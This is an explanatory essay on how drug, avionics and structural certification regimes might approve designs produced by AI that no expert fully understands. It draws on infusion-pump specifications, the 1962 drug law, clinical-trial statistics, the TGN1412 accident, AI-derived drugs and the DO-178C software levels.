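# Drug, Avionics and Structural Certification as Models for Approving AI-Generated Designs

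## What does it mean to approve a design that nobody fully understands?

Someone with legal authority has to agree that a design is safe enough before a company may sell a new drug, put a new flight-control program into service or open a new bridge to traffic. A certification regime is the set of rules, evidence and institutions through which an authority gives that permission. Medicine, aviation and civil engineering each have one, and each regime developed for designs that people made and other people could examine.

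AI systems now make designs too. An AI-driven search produced rentosertib, a drug candidate for a lung disease, and AI has also designed a floating foundation for wind turbines. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) had a generative model write the program that defines the geometry of a segment of wing spar, the beam that carries most of a wing's load. Specialists can still study all three. But an authority may soon receive a superhuman design, meaning a molecule, program or structure that passes every test but works in a way no available expert can fully follow. Whether the authority could responsibly approve it depends on what its staff had to understand when they approved ordinary designs, which differs a good deal between the three fields.

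### The artifact and the AI that made it

Most of the public debate is about approving AI systems themselves rather than the designs they produce. Proposals for an "FDA for AI", named after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would license those systems. *Certified Safe* (2024), one such blueprint, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on safety experiments. The blueprint borrows the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for certifying types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to train a large model, would agree a list of requirements with the regulator, and would then run experiments to meet each one before release. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have examined how well the FDA pattern suits such models. According to *The strongest AI bills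 yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three serious bills on advanced AI before Congress in December 2026, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before use.

This section is about approving the artifact, meaning the drug, program or structure that someone submits, which is a separate question from whether the AI that designed it is safe. An AI that a regulator has licensed as safe to release can still design a pump that overdoses patients, and an untrustworthy AI can produce a roof truss that any engineer could check by hand. Tan points out that a deterministic checker can decide whether an artifact has a formally stated property, regardless of how the artifact was produced. The wing-spar program passed all 23 such checks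 at the first attempt, and nobody had to decide whether the model was trustworthy before accepting the program.

In the later steps of the same demonstration, the computed stresses looked favorable, but the evidence that they would hold on a finer computational mesh fell short of the standard Tan had set in advance. The stress criteria therefore went to an engineer for judgment, and a license for the AI would not have helped with that.

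*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) defends a similar separation for science. It argues that scientists can reach well-justified findings with the help of a neural network they cannot interpret, because the justification depends on the part the network plays in a wider process of discovery. This seems right, but the separation is not complete. If the AI that designed a drug also produced or selected the evidence for it, an approver has to consider facts about the AI when judging that evidence.

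### A pain pump and its specification

Engineers use four terms for checking a design, and the infusion pump can illustrate all of them. An infusion pump delivers fluid into a patient's body at a programmed rate. A patient-controlled analgesia pump, or pain pump, also has a button with which the patient can request an extra dose of painkiller, called a bolus. Infusion pumps do a lot of good but have also hurt people. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) on infusion pumps counts about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 through 2009, along with 87 recalls, and attributes many of the problems to deficient design and engineering.

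A specification is a written statement of what a design must and must not do. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) adds the useful condition that people must be able to inspect it, so an idea of correct behavior that exists only in a language model's weights does not count. The pain pump has a detailed public specification, which researchers wrote at the FDA's request as an example for industry. It describes a slow continuous flow, called the basal rate, and extra doses, called boluses. One requirement is that the pump refuse any bolus that would take the patient over the maximum dose allowed in a set period.

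Verification checks that a design meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification describes what is wanted. The FDA's guidance on software, as quoted by Medical Device Network, describes validation as confirmation that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses". The difference matters when a specification is wrong, as the pump's was. In *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024) translated the pump's requirements by hand into a logical model and used an automated reasoner to check whether they allowed an overdose.

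It found a case in which the pump exceeds its limit. In this case, the limit allows two and a half boluses in four hours, and the pump starts at minute 60. If the patient presses the button at minutes 300, 340 and 380, the pump correctly withholds the third bolus. If the patient presses at minutes 100, 140 and 180, the four-hour window includes time before the pump was running, which leaves room under the limit for a third bolus. As the window slides forward, basal flow gradually replaces that empty time and pushes the total over the limit, by up to half a milliliter, from about minute 295 to minute 340. The specification doesn't require the pump to cut the basal flow when this happens, and its writers confirmed that they had left that requirement out by accident.

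So a manufacturer could build a pump that meets every requirement in the document, verify it without error, and still have a pump that exceeds the safe dose. Only validation could catch the error, and there is no definite point at which validation is complete. An ordinary tester would have needed luck to pick the right times to press the buttons. The follow-up paper, *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), describes a method that depends less on luck. The reasoner starts from a routine "sunny day" scenario and computes which dose limits and time windows would produce an overdose. After Vašíček and colleagues added the missing requirement, the same search found no overdose. They note that this does not prove the pump safe, since a different scenario might still reveal one.

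The same gap exists outside medical devices. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on AI-produced research, distinguishes an author's claim from the formal statement that a tool checks. Even if the tool checks the statement reliably, its result may be irrelevant to the claim.

The fourth term, test oracle, means whatever decides whether an observed output is correct. Suppose a test pushes the pump's flow above the prescribed rate for thirty seconds and no alarm sounds. Vašíček and colleagues found that one part of the specification requires an alarm after ten seconds and another part after one minute, so the pump fails the test under the first passage and passes under the second. Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by what would justify the verdict. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, all of them about oracles that involve language models, verdicts were reached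 without a specification. An oracle that takes the existing code as its authority is particularly weak here. It would detect a change in how a later version of the pump behaved, but it would accept the missing basal limit as normal.

### Four things an approver might understand

Fully understanding a design involves several kinds of knowledge, and the regimes do not all require the same ones. Dividing this knowledge into four kinds makes the regimes easier to compare, though the division does not come from any regulation or standard and the boundaries are sometimes unclear.

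Understanding a design's purpose and hazards means knowing what the design should do and which outcomes would count as harm. The pump, for example, should relieve pain without ever exceeding the safe dose or letting the needle clot. Understanding the mechanism means knowing how the design produces its effect. In the pump, the mechanism is the rules and code that turn a button press into a flow of drug. Understanding carry-over means knowing why test results should hold in use. Understanding provenance means knowing how the design and its evidence came about, and whether that process deserves trust.

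People can understand how a design works without knowing its hazards. The FDA's white paper describes pump screens that do not make clear whether to enter patient data in pounds or kilograms. A programmer could explain every line of the dose calculation behind such a screen without ever having considered that a nurse might type in pounds. The overdose flaw is closer to the reverse case. The people who wrote that specification knew that exceeding the maximum dose was a harm and wrote a scenario about preventing it, but they did not see how their own rules would interact over four hours.

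Test results can fail to carry over to real use even when they are correct and the engineers understand the design. FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes "key bounce", in which a pump reads one keystroke as several, so that a user enters 10 milliliters an hour and the device registers 100. A laboratory that tested the dosing software by sending it rates through a cable would miss this problem, even if every result were correct and the engineers understood the software completely, because on the ward the rate is entered on a keypad. To know that the laboratory results carry over, someone has to know how the two settings differ and have a reason to think the differences are harmless. Draft FDA guidance in 2010 recommended validation tests specific to the setting of use, hospital or home, to reveal problems of this sort.

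Approvers often rely on a design's provenance because its mechanism is hard to understand. On its page about pump software, the FDA notes that a modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code, and that comprehensive system-level testing is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. The agency has historically looked at how the manufacturer developed the software, and it concedes that this gives "only indirect insight" into the software's quality. An approver may therefore know who wrote and reviewed the code, and under what procedures, but have only a rough idea of how it works. Conversely, a competent reviewer could come to understand a fifty-line controller of unknown authorship in an afternoon. The code's origin would then hardly matter, but the origin of any accompanying test report still would, since a clean report from an unknown laboratory might describe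 the only successful run out of twenty.

One kind of understanding can therefore partly make up for the lack of another, which makes it conceivable to approve a superhuman design. By definition, the approver of such a design doesn't fully understand its mechanism. Approval would have to rely more on carry-over and provenance, and these may well not be enough, since people often judge carry-over by reasoning from mechanism. Purpose and hazards seem the hardest to do without, because an approver with no idea of what would count as harm could not say what a clinical trial should measure or what a test oracle should reject.

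### The three regimes in outline

American drug approval took shape after a disaster in 1937. As *Certified Safe* recounts, a company sold a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug that it had tested for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before sale, and amendments in 1962 brought in clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety. Tests play a somewhat different part in aviation certification, where their main purpose is to show compliance with written regulations, according to Alp in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Applicants may also show compliance by analysis, inspection or the architecture of the system. Structural engineers rely more on calculation, because they can't test a finished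 bridge to the breaking point and then open it to traffic.

The table gives American practice for drugs and airborne software. Arrangements for structures vary more from place to place. (The FDA reviews infusion pumps under its rules for medical devices, separately from drugs.)

| Regime | Submission | Main evidence | Who signs | What approval permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | An application covering the molecule, its manufacture and its proposed label | Clinical trials in patients, after laboratory and animal studies | FDA officials | Sale for the uses on the label |
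| Airborne software | Plans, requirements, code and test records, as part of the approval of an aircraft or its equipment | Reviews, tests and documented links from each requirement to code and tests, usually under the guidance DO-178C | The FAA, or people it authorizes to act for it | Use of that software in the approved aircraft or equipment |
| Structures | Drawings and calculations for a particular structure | Calculations showing that strength exceeds load by the margin in the code, with physical tests where calculation is not enough | The responsible engineer, usually with an independent checker or a building authority | Construction and use of that structure on its site |

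The regimes also differ in what happens to a design that falls short. Drug developers bring forward many candidates, and most of them fail. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) contrasts this approach with fixing flaws in the product. Engineers who find a fault in a program or a beam normally correct it, probably because they understand the mechanism well enough to see what to change.

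### Unfamiliar, laborious and beyond anyone

An approver can fail to understand a design in three quite different ways, and only one of them is new.

Some designs are unfamiliar only because the reviewer lacks training that other people have. Regulators routinely handle these by hiring or consulting a specialist. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of opacity, which comes from the practical limits of particular people, from that of systems that may be opaque in principle to both users and developers.

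Experts could understand other designs with enough effort. The 100,000 lines of pump code are an example. Any competent programmer can read any one of those lines, and a large team could probably explain all of them in a few years, but no approval process allows that much time.

There may also be designs that no human could follow, however long the deadline. Under a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, discussed in *Grounds for trust* (2019), a process is "essentially epistemically opaque" to someone if that person's nature, as a creature with finite time and a finite mind, makes it impossible to know all of the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. A common cause is the length of the process. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) attributes the opacity of computer simulations to their having more relevant steps than a human can follow.

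Much ordinary engineering is already opaque by that standard, since Humphreys thought most processes in computational science qualify and engineers use simulations every day. They trust those simulations because a person chose the equations and can explain in a paragraph why the answer should come out roughly as it does. A superhuman design might come without such an explanation. An approver may also be unable to tell whether an explanation is beyond human reach or would just take ten years to find, but the difference matters little for a decision due this year.

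Mathematicians met this problem first because they have software that can check a proof without a human reading it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) observes that a machine can follow a formal proof that a person perhaps cannot. When people had to read a proof to confirm it, they came to understand it along the way, but an exact checker can confirm a proof without anyone understanding it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao reports that a mild version of this is already happening. He describes a public database of problems that holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions, a substantial number of which no human expert has yet offered to verify and vouch for. Tao suggests that mathematicians treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification.

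That rule makes sense for a discipline whose purpose is largely to understand things, but it does not apply directly to a drug or a bridge. Patients want the drug to work, and the regulator's understanding does not in itself benefit them. An approver needs understanding in order to find errors that nobody thought to look for, and could do without it if another method found them as reliably. But people find many of these errors by accident. An engineer who reads pump code to confirm that it meets the requirements may wonder why nothing limits the basal flow, while a program that checks the same code against the same requirements will report that all of them hold.

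## How can a drug be approved when its mechanism is unknown?

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without knowing how it steadies mood. The manufacturers say so on the American label, because FDA rules require them to summarize the established mechanism of action or state that it is unknown. The makers of modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake, make a similar statement. Pink Sheet's *AI And The ‘Black Box’ Problem* reports that an FDA official gave another example at a public meeting in 2024. The common antidepressants known as SSRIs block the reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, but the official said "We have no clue" how that relieves depression.

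*Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target (the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on) and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. The second figure is higher because, as with SSRIs, pharmacologists can know what a drug binds to and still not know why the patient gets better. Both figures are well over a decade old. The shares are probably lower among recent approvals, because most new drugs now come from projects that started with a target.

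### From animal tests to an application

Before anyone takes a new drug, its developer tests it in animals, normally one rodent species and one non-rodent species, to find the highest dose that does no visible harm. FDA guidance from 2005 describes how to convert that into a first human dose. The developer divides each animal dose by a factor for the species, based on body surface area (about 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for monkeys and 1.8 for dogs), usually takes the lowest result, and divides it by at least ten for safety. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram and dogs tolerate 9, the human equivalents are about 8 and 5. The first volunteers would then get no more than 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. The arithmetic doesn't depend on how the drug works, though it assumes that the animals respond to the drug roughly as people do.

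The developer then asks the FDA for permission to begin human trials. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a page written for patients, the request must include the animal data, manufacturing information, study plans, any earlier human data and details of the investigators. A team including a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review it. They can stop the trial if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, but they rarely do. The trials then run in three phases, and the same page gives typical sizes and pass rates for each.

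| Phase | Participants | Length | Main question | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | Several months | What dose can people tolerate? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | What are the side effects, and how should a larger trial be designed? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug help? | About 25–30% |

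Multiplied together, these rates imply that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. The Phase 3 figure looks low, since an analysis of the years 2011 to 2020 by BIO, an industry group, and its partners found that more than half of Phase 3 programs advanced. Its estimate of the overall chance of approval was similar, at about 8%. By either estimate, most candidates fail in people after looking promising in the laboratory, even though their developers usually had a reasonable explanation of why they should work.

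A developer whose drug survives testing applies for permission to sell it. The current statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, requires the application to include full reports on safety and effectiveness, the drug's components and composition, the manufacturing methods, samples on request, the proposed label, and patent information. It does not list an explanation of how the drug works among these requirements.

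### The legal standard of 1962

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* set the main test for approval, which is "substantial evidence" that a drug will have the effect claimed on its label. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations," including clinical ones, by experts trained to evaluate effectiveness. The evidence must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have that effect. The definition doesn't require them to understand how the molecule works.

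The 1962 law also gave six grounds for refusing an application: inadequate safety tests, results that fail to show the drug is safe, poor manufacturing, too little information to judge safety, a lack of substantial evidence of the drug's effect, and a misleading label. Officials must refuse if any of these applies and approve if none does. They therefore cannot reject a safe and effective drug merely because nobody can explain how it works.

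The safety tests, however, must use "all methods reasonably applicable," and an official could plausibly count laboratory studies of mechanism among them. The law therefore allows more ignorance about why a drug works than about how it might do harm.

### What randomization replaces

If a doctor gives a new drug to some heart patients and not to others, and the treated patients live longer, the drug may have saved them, or the doctor may have chosen the healthier ones. To work out which, an investigator would need to know everything else that affects survival and adjust for it. Random assignment makes this unnecessary. If chance decides who gets the drug, age, smoking, genes and factors nobody has thought of will differ between the groups only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

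The aspirin results of ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, show how the calculation works. The trial randomly assigned 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks to take aspirin or a placebo for a month. Over five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 people in the aspirin group (9.4%) died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 in the placebo group (11.8%), a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

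The standard error measures how far chance could have moved that difference. It is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n for the two groups, where p is a group's death rate and n is its size. Here it is about 0.47 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.5 to 3.4 points. If aspirin did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this wide less than once in a million trials. At the best estimate, doctors prevent one death for about every 41 patients they treat with aspirin.

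By 1988 researchers knew that aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping together, but the calculation didn't use that fact, and it would be the same for a molecule that an AI designed in a way no chemist could follow. The calculation does require that someone chose to count deaths, that the assignment was really random, and that nobody lost or altered the records. The result covers only average effects, over the length of the trial, in people like those who took part. Even a large trial can miss a harm that affects one patient in several thousand.

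### The price of a second trial

A drug that does nothing still has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial at the usual statistical threshold. The FDA long guarded against this by normally asking for two convincing trials. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Congress had allowed approval on that basis since 1997. They acknowledged that a second trial cuts the chance of a false positive from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but argued that biologists now understand drugs well enough to provide much of the same assurance without one. Evidence about mechanism can count as confirmation, but they said the agency may still require more trials when a drug's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific." In *Experts react to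 FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

In June 2026 the FDA followed with draft guidance that expresses the same trade-off in terms of probability. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the right threshold now depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial began. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. One trial of each would produce 90 true successes and about 22 false ones, so about one success in five would be a drug that doesn't work. Requiring success in two trials would leave 81 true successes and, on average, less than one false one. But if half of the candidates worked,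 fewer than 3% of successes would be false after a single trial of each.

Knowing a drug's mechanism is one way to raise that starting probability. A developer who can't explain a drug may have to pay for another trial instead. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, a substantial but ordinary expense for a large drug company. The extra trial protects against chance results better than most mechanistic arguments would, so the approval system has a workable way to establish the effectiveness of a drug that nobody understands.

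### When a measurement stands in for the outcome

Approving a drug whose mechanism is unknown depends on measuring an outcome that matters to patients. Trials that count deaths are slow, so investigators often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumor size, and infer the benefit from it. To justify that inference, they must explain how the surrogate, the disease and the drug are connected.

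Cardiologists in the 1980s had a plausible account of how two drugs already on the market, encainide and flecainide, would prevent deaths after a heart attack. Survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats. To test whether they also prevented deaths, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomized only those whose extra beats had been suppressed. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate endpoint in every patient who was randomized.

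Echt and colleagues reported the outcome in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The formula used for aspirin gives a difference of 4.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 7.2, but this time the difference favored placebo.

Pharmacologists knew a lot about these drugs, including that they block the channels through which sodium enters heart cells. They did not realize that in a damaged heart, the resulting slower electrical conduction can itself set off a fatal rhythm. Partial knowledge of the mechanism made doctors confident in the surrogate until a trial that measured deaths proved them wrong.

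Surrogates can also work well. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts, after which deaths from the disease fell sharply. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA prefers direct clinical outcomes where feasible in its June 2026 draft, and wants a scientific justification linking any surrogate to such an outcome. That justification would be hard to give for a superhuman design. Doctors trust a surrogate largely because of experience with earlier drugs, and a molecule that acts by an unfamiliar route might improve the measurement while harming the patient in another way. The cautious course would be to insist on outcomes such as survival and accept a longer trial.

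### The first dose of TGN1412

Researchers can't use a trial's results to decide whether it is safe to begin that trial. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate the immune system's T cells through a surface protein called CD28. Within about 90 minutes the men had severe inflammatory reactions, and within a day all six were critically ill with several organs failing. All six survived, and Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated them, described the cases later that year.

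The developer, TeGenero, gave volunteers a lower dose than the usual calculation allowed. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by 3.1 gives a human equivalent of about 16, and the tenfold safety factor reduces this to 1.6. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times less than the monkeys had tolerated.

Eastwood and colleagues reported in 2010 that one type of T cell carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkey species TeGenero had used, which would explain why the monkeys stayed well. Tests on human blood cells before the trial had missed the danger too. Stebbings and colleagues found in 2007 that the antibody had little effect on human cells in solution but produced a strong response when they fixed it to a surface. So even a test on the right cells could wrongly suggest that the antibody was safe unless the person designing the test had some idea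 of how it worked.

A British expert group set up after the accident recommended basing the first dose of such drugs on the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, rather than only on the largest dose that animals tolerate. It also recommended treating one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next. In London, staff had given all six men the drug in little more than an hour.

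The second recommendation is more useful for a drug that nobody understands, because it doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. The developer of a superhuman molecule might be unable to predict its biological effect, but an extremely low first dose, small increases and long waits between volunteers would still limit how many people an unexpected reaction could harm. These precautions wouldn't protect the first person to reach a dangerous dose, and they work poorly against harms that take months to appear.

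### Where regulators accept mechanism instead of a trial

When a trial of effectiveness in patients would be unethical, impractical or a waste of time, regulators can accept less evidence from patients, but they ask for more biological knowledge.

Under the Animal Rule, which the FDA adopted in 2002, a developer may show that a drug works in animals when human studies would be infeasible or unethical, such as exposing volunteers to anthrax to test a treatment. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the poison or infection causes harm and how the drug prevents it. The drug should normally improve an outcome such as survival in more than one species whose response is likely to predict the human one. The developer must also know enough about how the drug behaves in the body to choose a human dose. The FDA approved raxibacumab for inhalational anthrax on this basis in 2012, using survival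 data from rabbits and monkeys and safety data from healthy people.

Biosimilars are near copies of drugs made in living cells, such as antibodies. The original has already been through clinical trials, so what remains is to check whether the copy differs in a way that matters. In draft guidance of October 2025, the FDA proposed dropping the comparative efficacy trial in many cases, provided that laboratories can characterize both products well and scientists understand how the measured features relate to clinical effect. Human studies would still compare how the body handles the two products. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, by Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, a developer of biological drugs, contrasts this with an AI-made Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has validated in humans. Epstein and Niazi would require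 an efficacy trial for that drug because nobody has established whether acting on the target helps patients. This seems right, and the case for a trial is stronger when the molecule's target is also in doubt.

The most recent route is for therapies made for very few patients, sometimes just one. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy built to correct his own mutation, and no developer could run a conventional randomized trial of a treatment like that. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft from February, sets out how developers could still win approval. As Arnold & Porter summarize the article in which officials first described the idea, the evidence would consist of:

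- a well-understood disease biology
- a therapy aimed at the underlying abnormality
- proof that the therapy reached or edited its target
- a record of how the disease runs untreated
- improvement in the patients

According to another law firm's analysis, Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026), the legal standard stays the same, but the first study in humans would be the main evidence for approval.

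In some cases the FDA would go further and let knowledge of mechanism support the use of treatments that no patient has yet received. Becaris Publishing's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism framework* quotes the draft as saying that a "highly supported plausible mechanism of action" could justify adding new variants of a gene-editing product to those already studied. On October 27, 2026, the agency issued a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on applications for such products and on managing them after approval. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products* reports that the second draft includes products with several variants developed under one trial application. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes it as a framework for treating different subsets of patients with the same disease.

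As of late 2026, the route consists of draft, non-binding recommendations, and developers have reason to be cautious. Ropes & Gray note that over the previous year the FDA had turned down several rare-disease therapies and asked for conventional randomized trials, which is hard to reconcile with the flexibility in the draft. One official has suggested that the framework could apply even to common diseases that meet the criteria. A superhuman therapy could still hardly qualify, because the framework accepts evidence from so few patients on the grounds that experts can follow every step from the mutation to the cure.

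### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The drug with the best claim to an AI origin is probably rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how one AI method identified the protein TNIK as a target and another generated a molecule to block it. The developers went from choosing the target to nominating a candidate drug in about 18 months, then tested it in animals and later in a Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

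The Phase 2a trial in China enrolled 71 patients and mainly tested safety. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, patients were randomly assigned in equal proportions to placebo or one of three regimens (30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day) for 12 weeks. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity or diarrhea, but serious treatment-related side effects were uncommon and occurred at similar rates across the groups, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

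Attention focused on forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the 60-milligram group and fell by an average of 20.3 on placebo, with fewer than 20 patients in each group. Xu and colleagues, who ran the trial, gave a confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters for the treated group, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Combining the two results, as in the aspirin example, gives a difference of about 119 milliliters, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 250. This is encouraging for so small a trial, but chance could still explain it. The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive, but blood markers of scarring fell, as *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* notes, which fits the proposed mechanism.

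A Phase 3 trial of rentosertib should settle the matter. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the plan is for about 320 patients at 47 centers in China to take the drug or a placebo for a year. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, is closer to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA has given the application priority review and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. There is disagreement over whether zasocitinib would be the first approved AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. However, the drug blocks TYK2, a protein that drug developers were already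 targeting. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound that dates from 2020.

The label makes little difference to the approval, since trials test whether patients' skin clears, regardless of which software suggested the compound. Neither drug is a superhuman design, which matters more here. Chemists know which protein each one blocks, and they can describe the pocket in TNIK where rentosertib sits. The AI's most original contribution to rentosertib was linking TNIK to fibrosis, a hypothesis that people can understand and test.

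If an AI had a long record of successful drugs, regulators might have a reason besides mechanism to expect its next candidate to work, but no AI has such a record yet. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that few AI drugs have reached trials. Those that have tend to do better than other drugs in Phase 1, but the advantage may not last, and at least one prominent candidate, for the nerve disease ALS, failed at an early stage.

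The FDA's draft guidance on AI, issued in January 2025, follows the same division between molecule and evidence. It covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not the use of AI in drug discovery. Under the guidance, a developer should state what question the model helps to answer and what role it plays. The developer then assesses the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence of the model's credibility should be.

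FDA officials had already indicated that such a model need not be explainable. At the 2024 meeting that Pink Sheet covered, Tala Fakhouri said the agency put more weight on knowing a model's training data and methods. Her colleague Hussein Ezzeldin said an opaque model would be "a hard pill to swallow" if it were the only evidence, but that agreement with other data would count as a kind of validation.

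### Which kinds of understanding the regime needs

Drug regulators can judge whether a drug works without understanding its mechanism, as long as the developer can run randomized trials that measure what patients care about. But they still need to understand the drug's purpose and hazards. If the organizers of the arrhythmia trial had counted extra heartbeats instead of deaths, they would have reported a success, and better statistics would not have corrected the mistake.

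Reviewers need to understand less about how test results carry over to patients at the end of the process than at the beginning. In Phase 3, the test subjects are patients with the disease, taking the same product that the company intends to sell, and manufacturing rules exist partly to keep that product the same. Reviewers still have to ask how the trial's patients differ from everyone else who will take the drug, but this difference is much smaller than the one between monkeys and humans.

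A reviewer can largely ignore whether a chemist, an algorithm or an accident produced a compound, but has to know who randomized the patients, who measured the outcomes and what happened to the people who dropped out. Under a law passed by Congress, an untrue statement of a material fact in an application is a ground for withdrawing approval.

For a drug designed by a superhuman AI, the hardest decision would probably come years before approval, when the developer has to choose the animals, the laboratory tests and the first human dose. Randomization can't help with those choices, and the developer might have no better reason than TeGenero had to expect people to react as the animals did.

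## What must an avionics certifier understand about the software?

When an airliner lands, panels called ground spoilers rise from the tops of its wings and remove most of the lift, so the airplane's weight settles onto the wheels and the brakes can grip. On many airliners, software controls when they rise. If it raises them too late, the airplane may run off the end of the runway. If it raises them just before landing, the airplane may hit the ground hard enough to break up.

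Aviation certifiers can't rely on testing to approve software the way drug regulators rely on trials to show whether a molecule works. The failure rate they require is so low that confirming it by testing would take more than 100,000 years of flying. They rely instead on engineers who can explain what each part of the program is for. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, sets out the evidence those engineers must produce. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* dates it to December 2011 and describes its changes to the core of the previous version, DO-178B, as relatively modest, so findings about DO-178B mostly still apply.

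### From a hazard to a software level

Engineers begin with the whole airplane. They list the ways each function could fail and judge how serious each failure would be for the people on board. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) sets out the five categories of severity used in American and European rules, with their target probabilities. The worst failure the software could cause determines its level, and the level sets how many of the guidance's objectives the developer must meet. The counts below are for DO-178B.

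| Failure category | Effect | Target probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | One in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload | One in 100,000 | C | 57 |
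| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | – | D | 28 |
| No effect | None on safety or workload | – | E | 0 |

If the spoilers fail to rise, the airplane needs more runway, and the engineers might rate that failure as major or hazardous. If they rise a few seconds before landing, the result could be catastrophic. As Rushby notes, an unintended action is often more serious than the loss of a function. The spoiler program is therefore assigned Level A. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, so the program can't depend on one switch.

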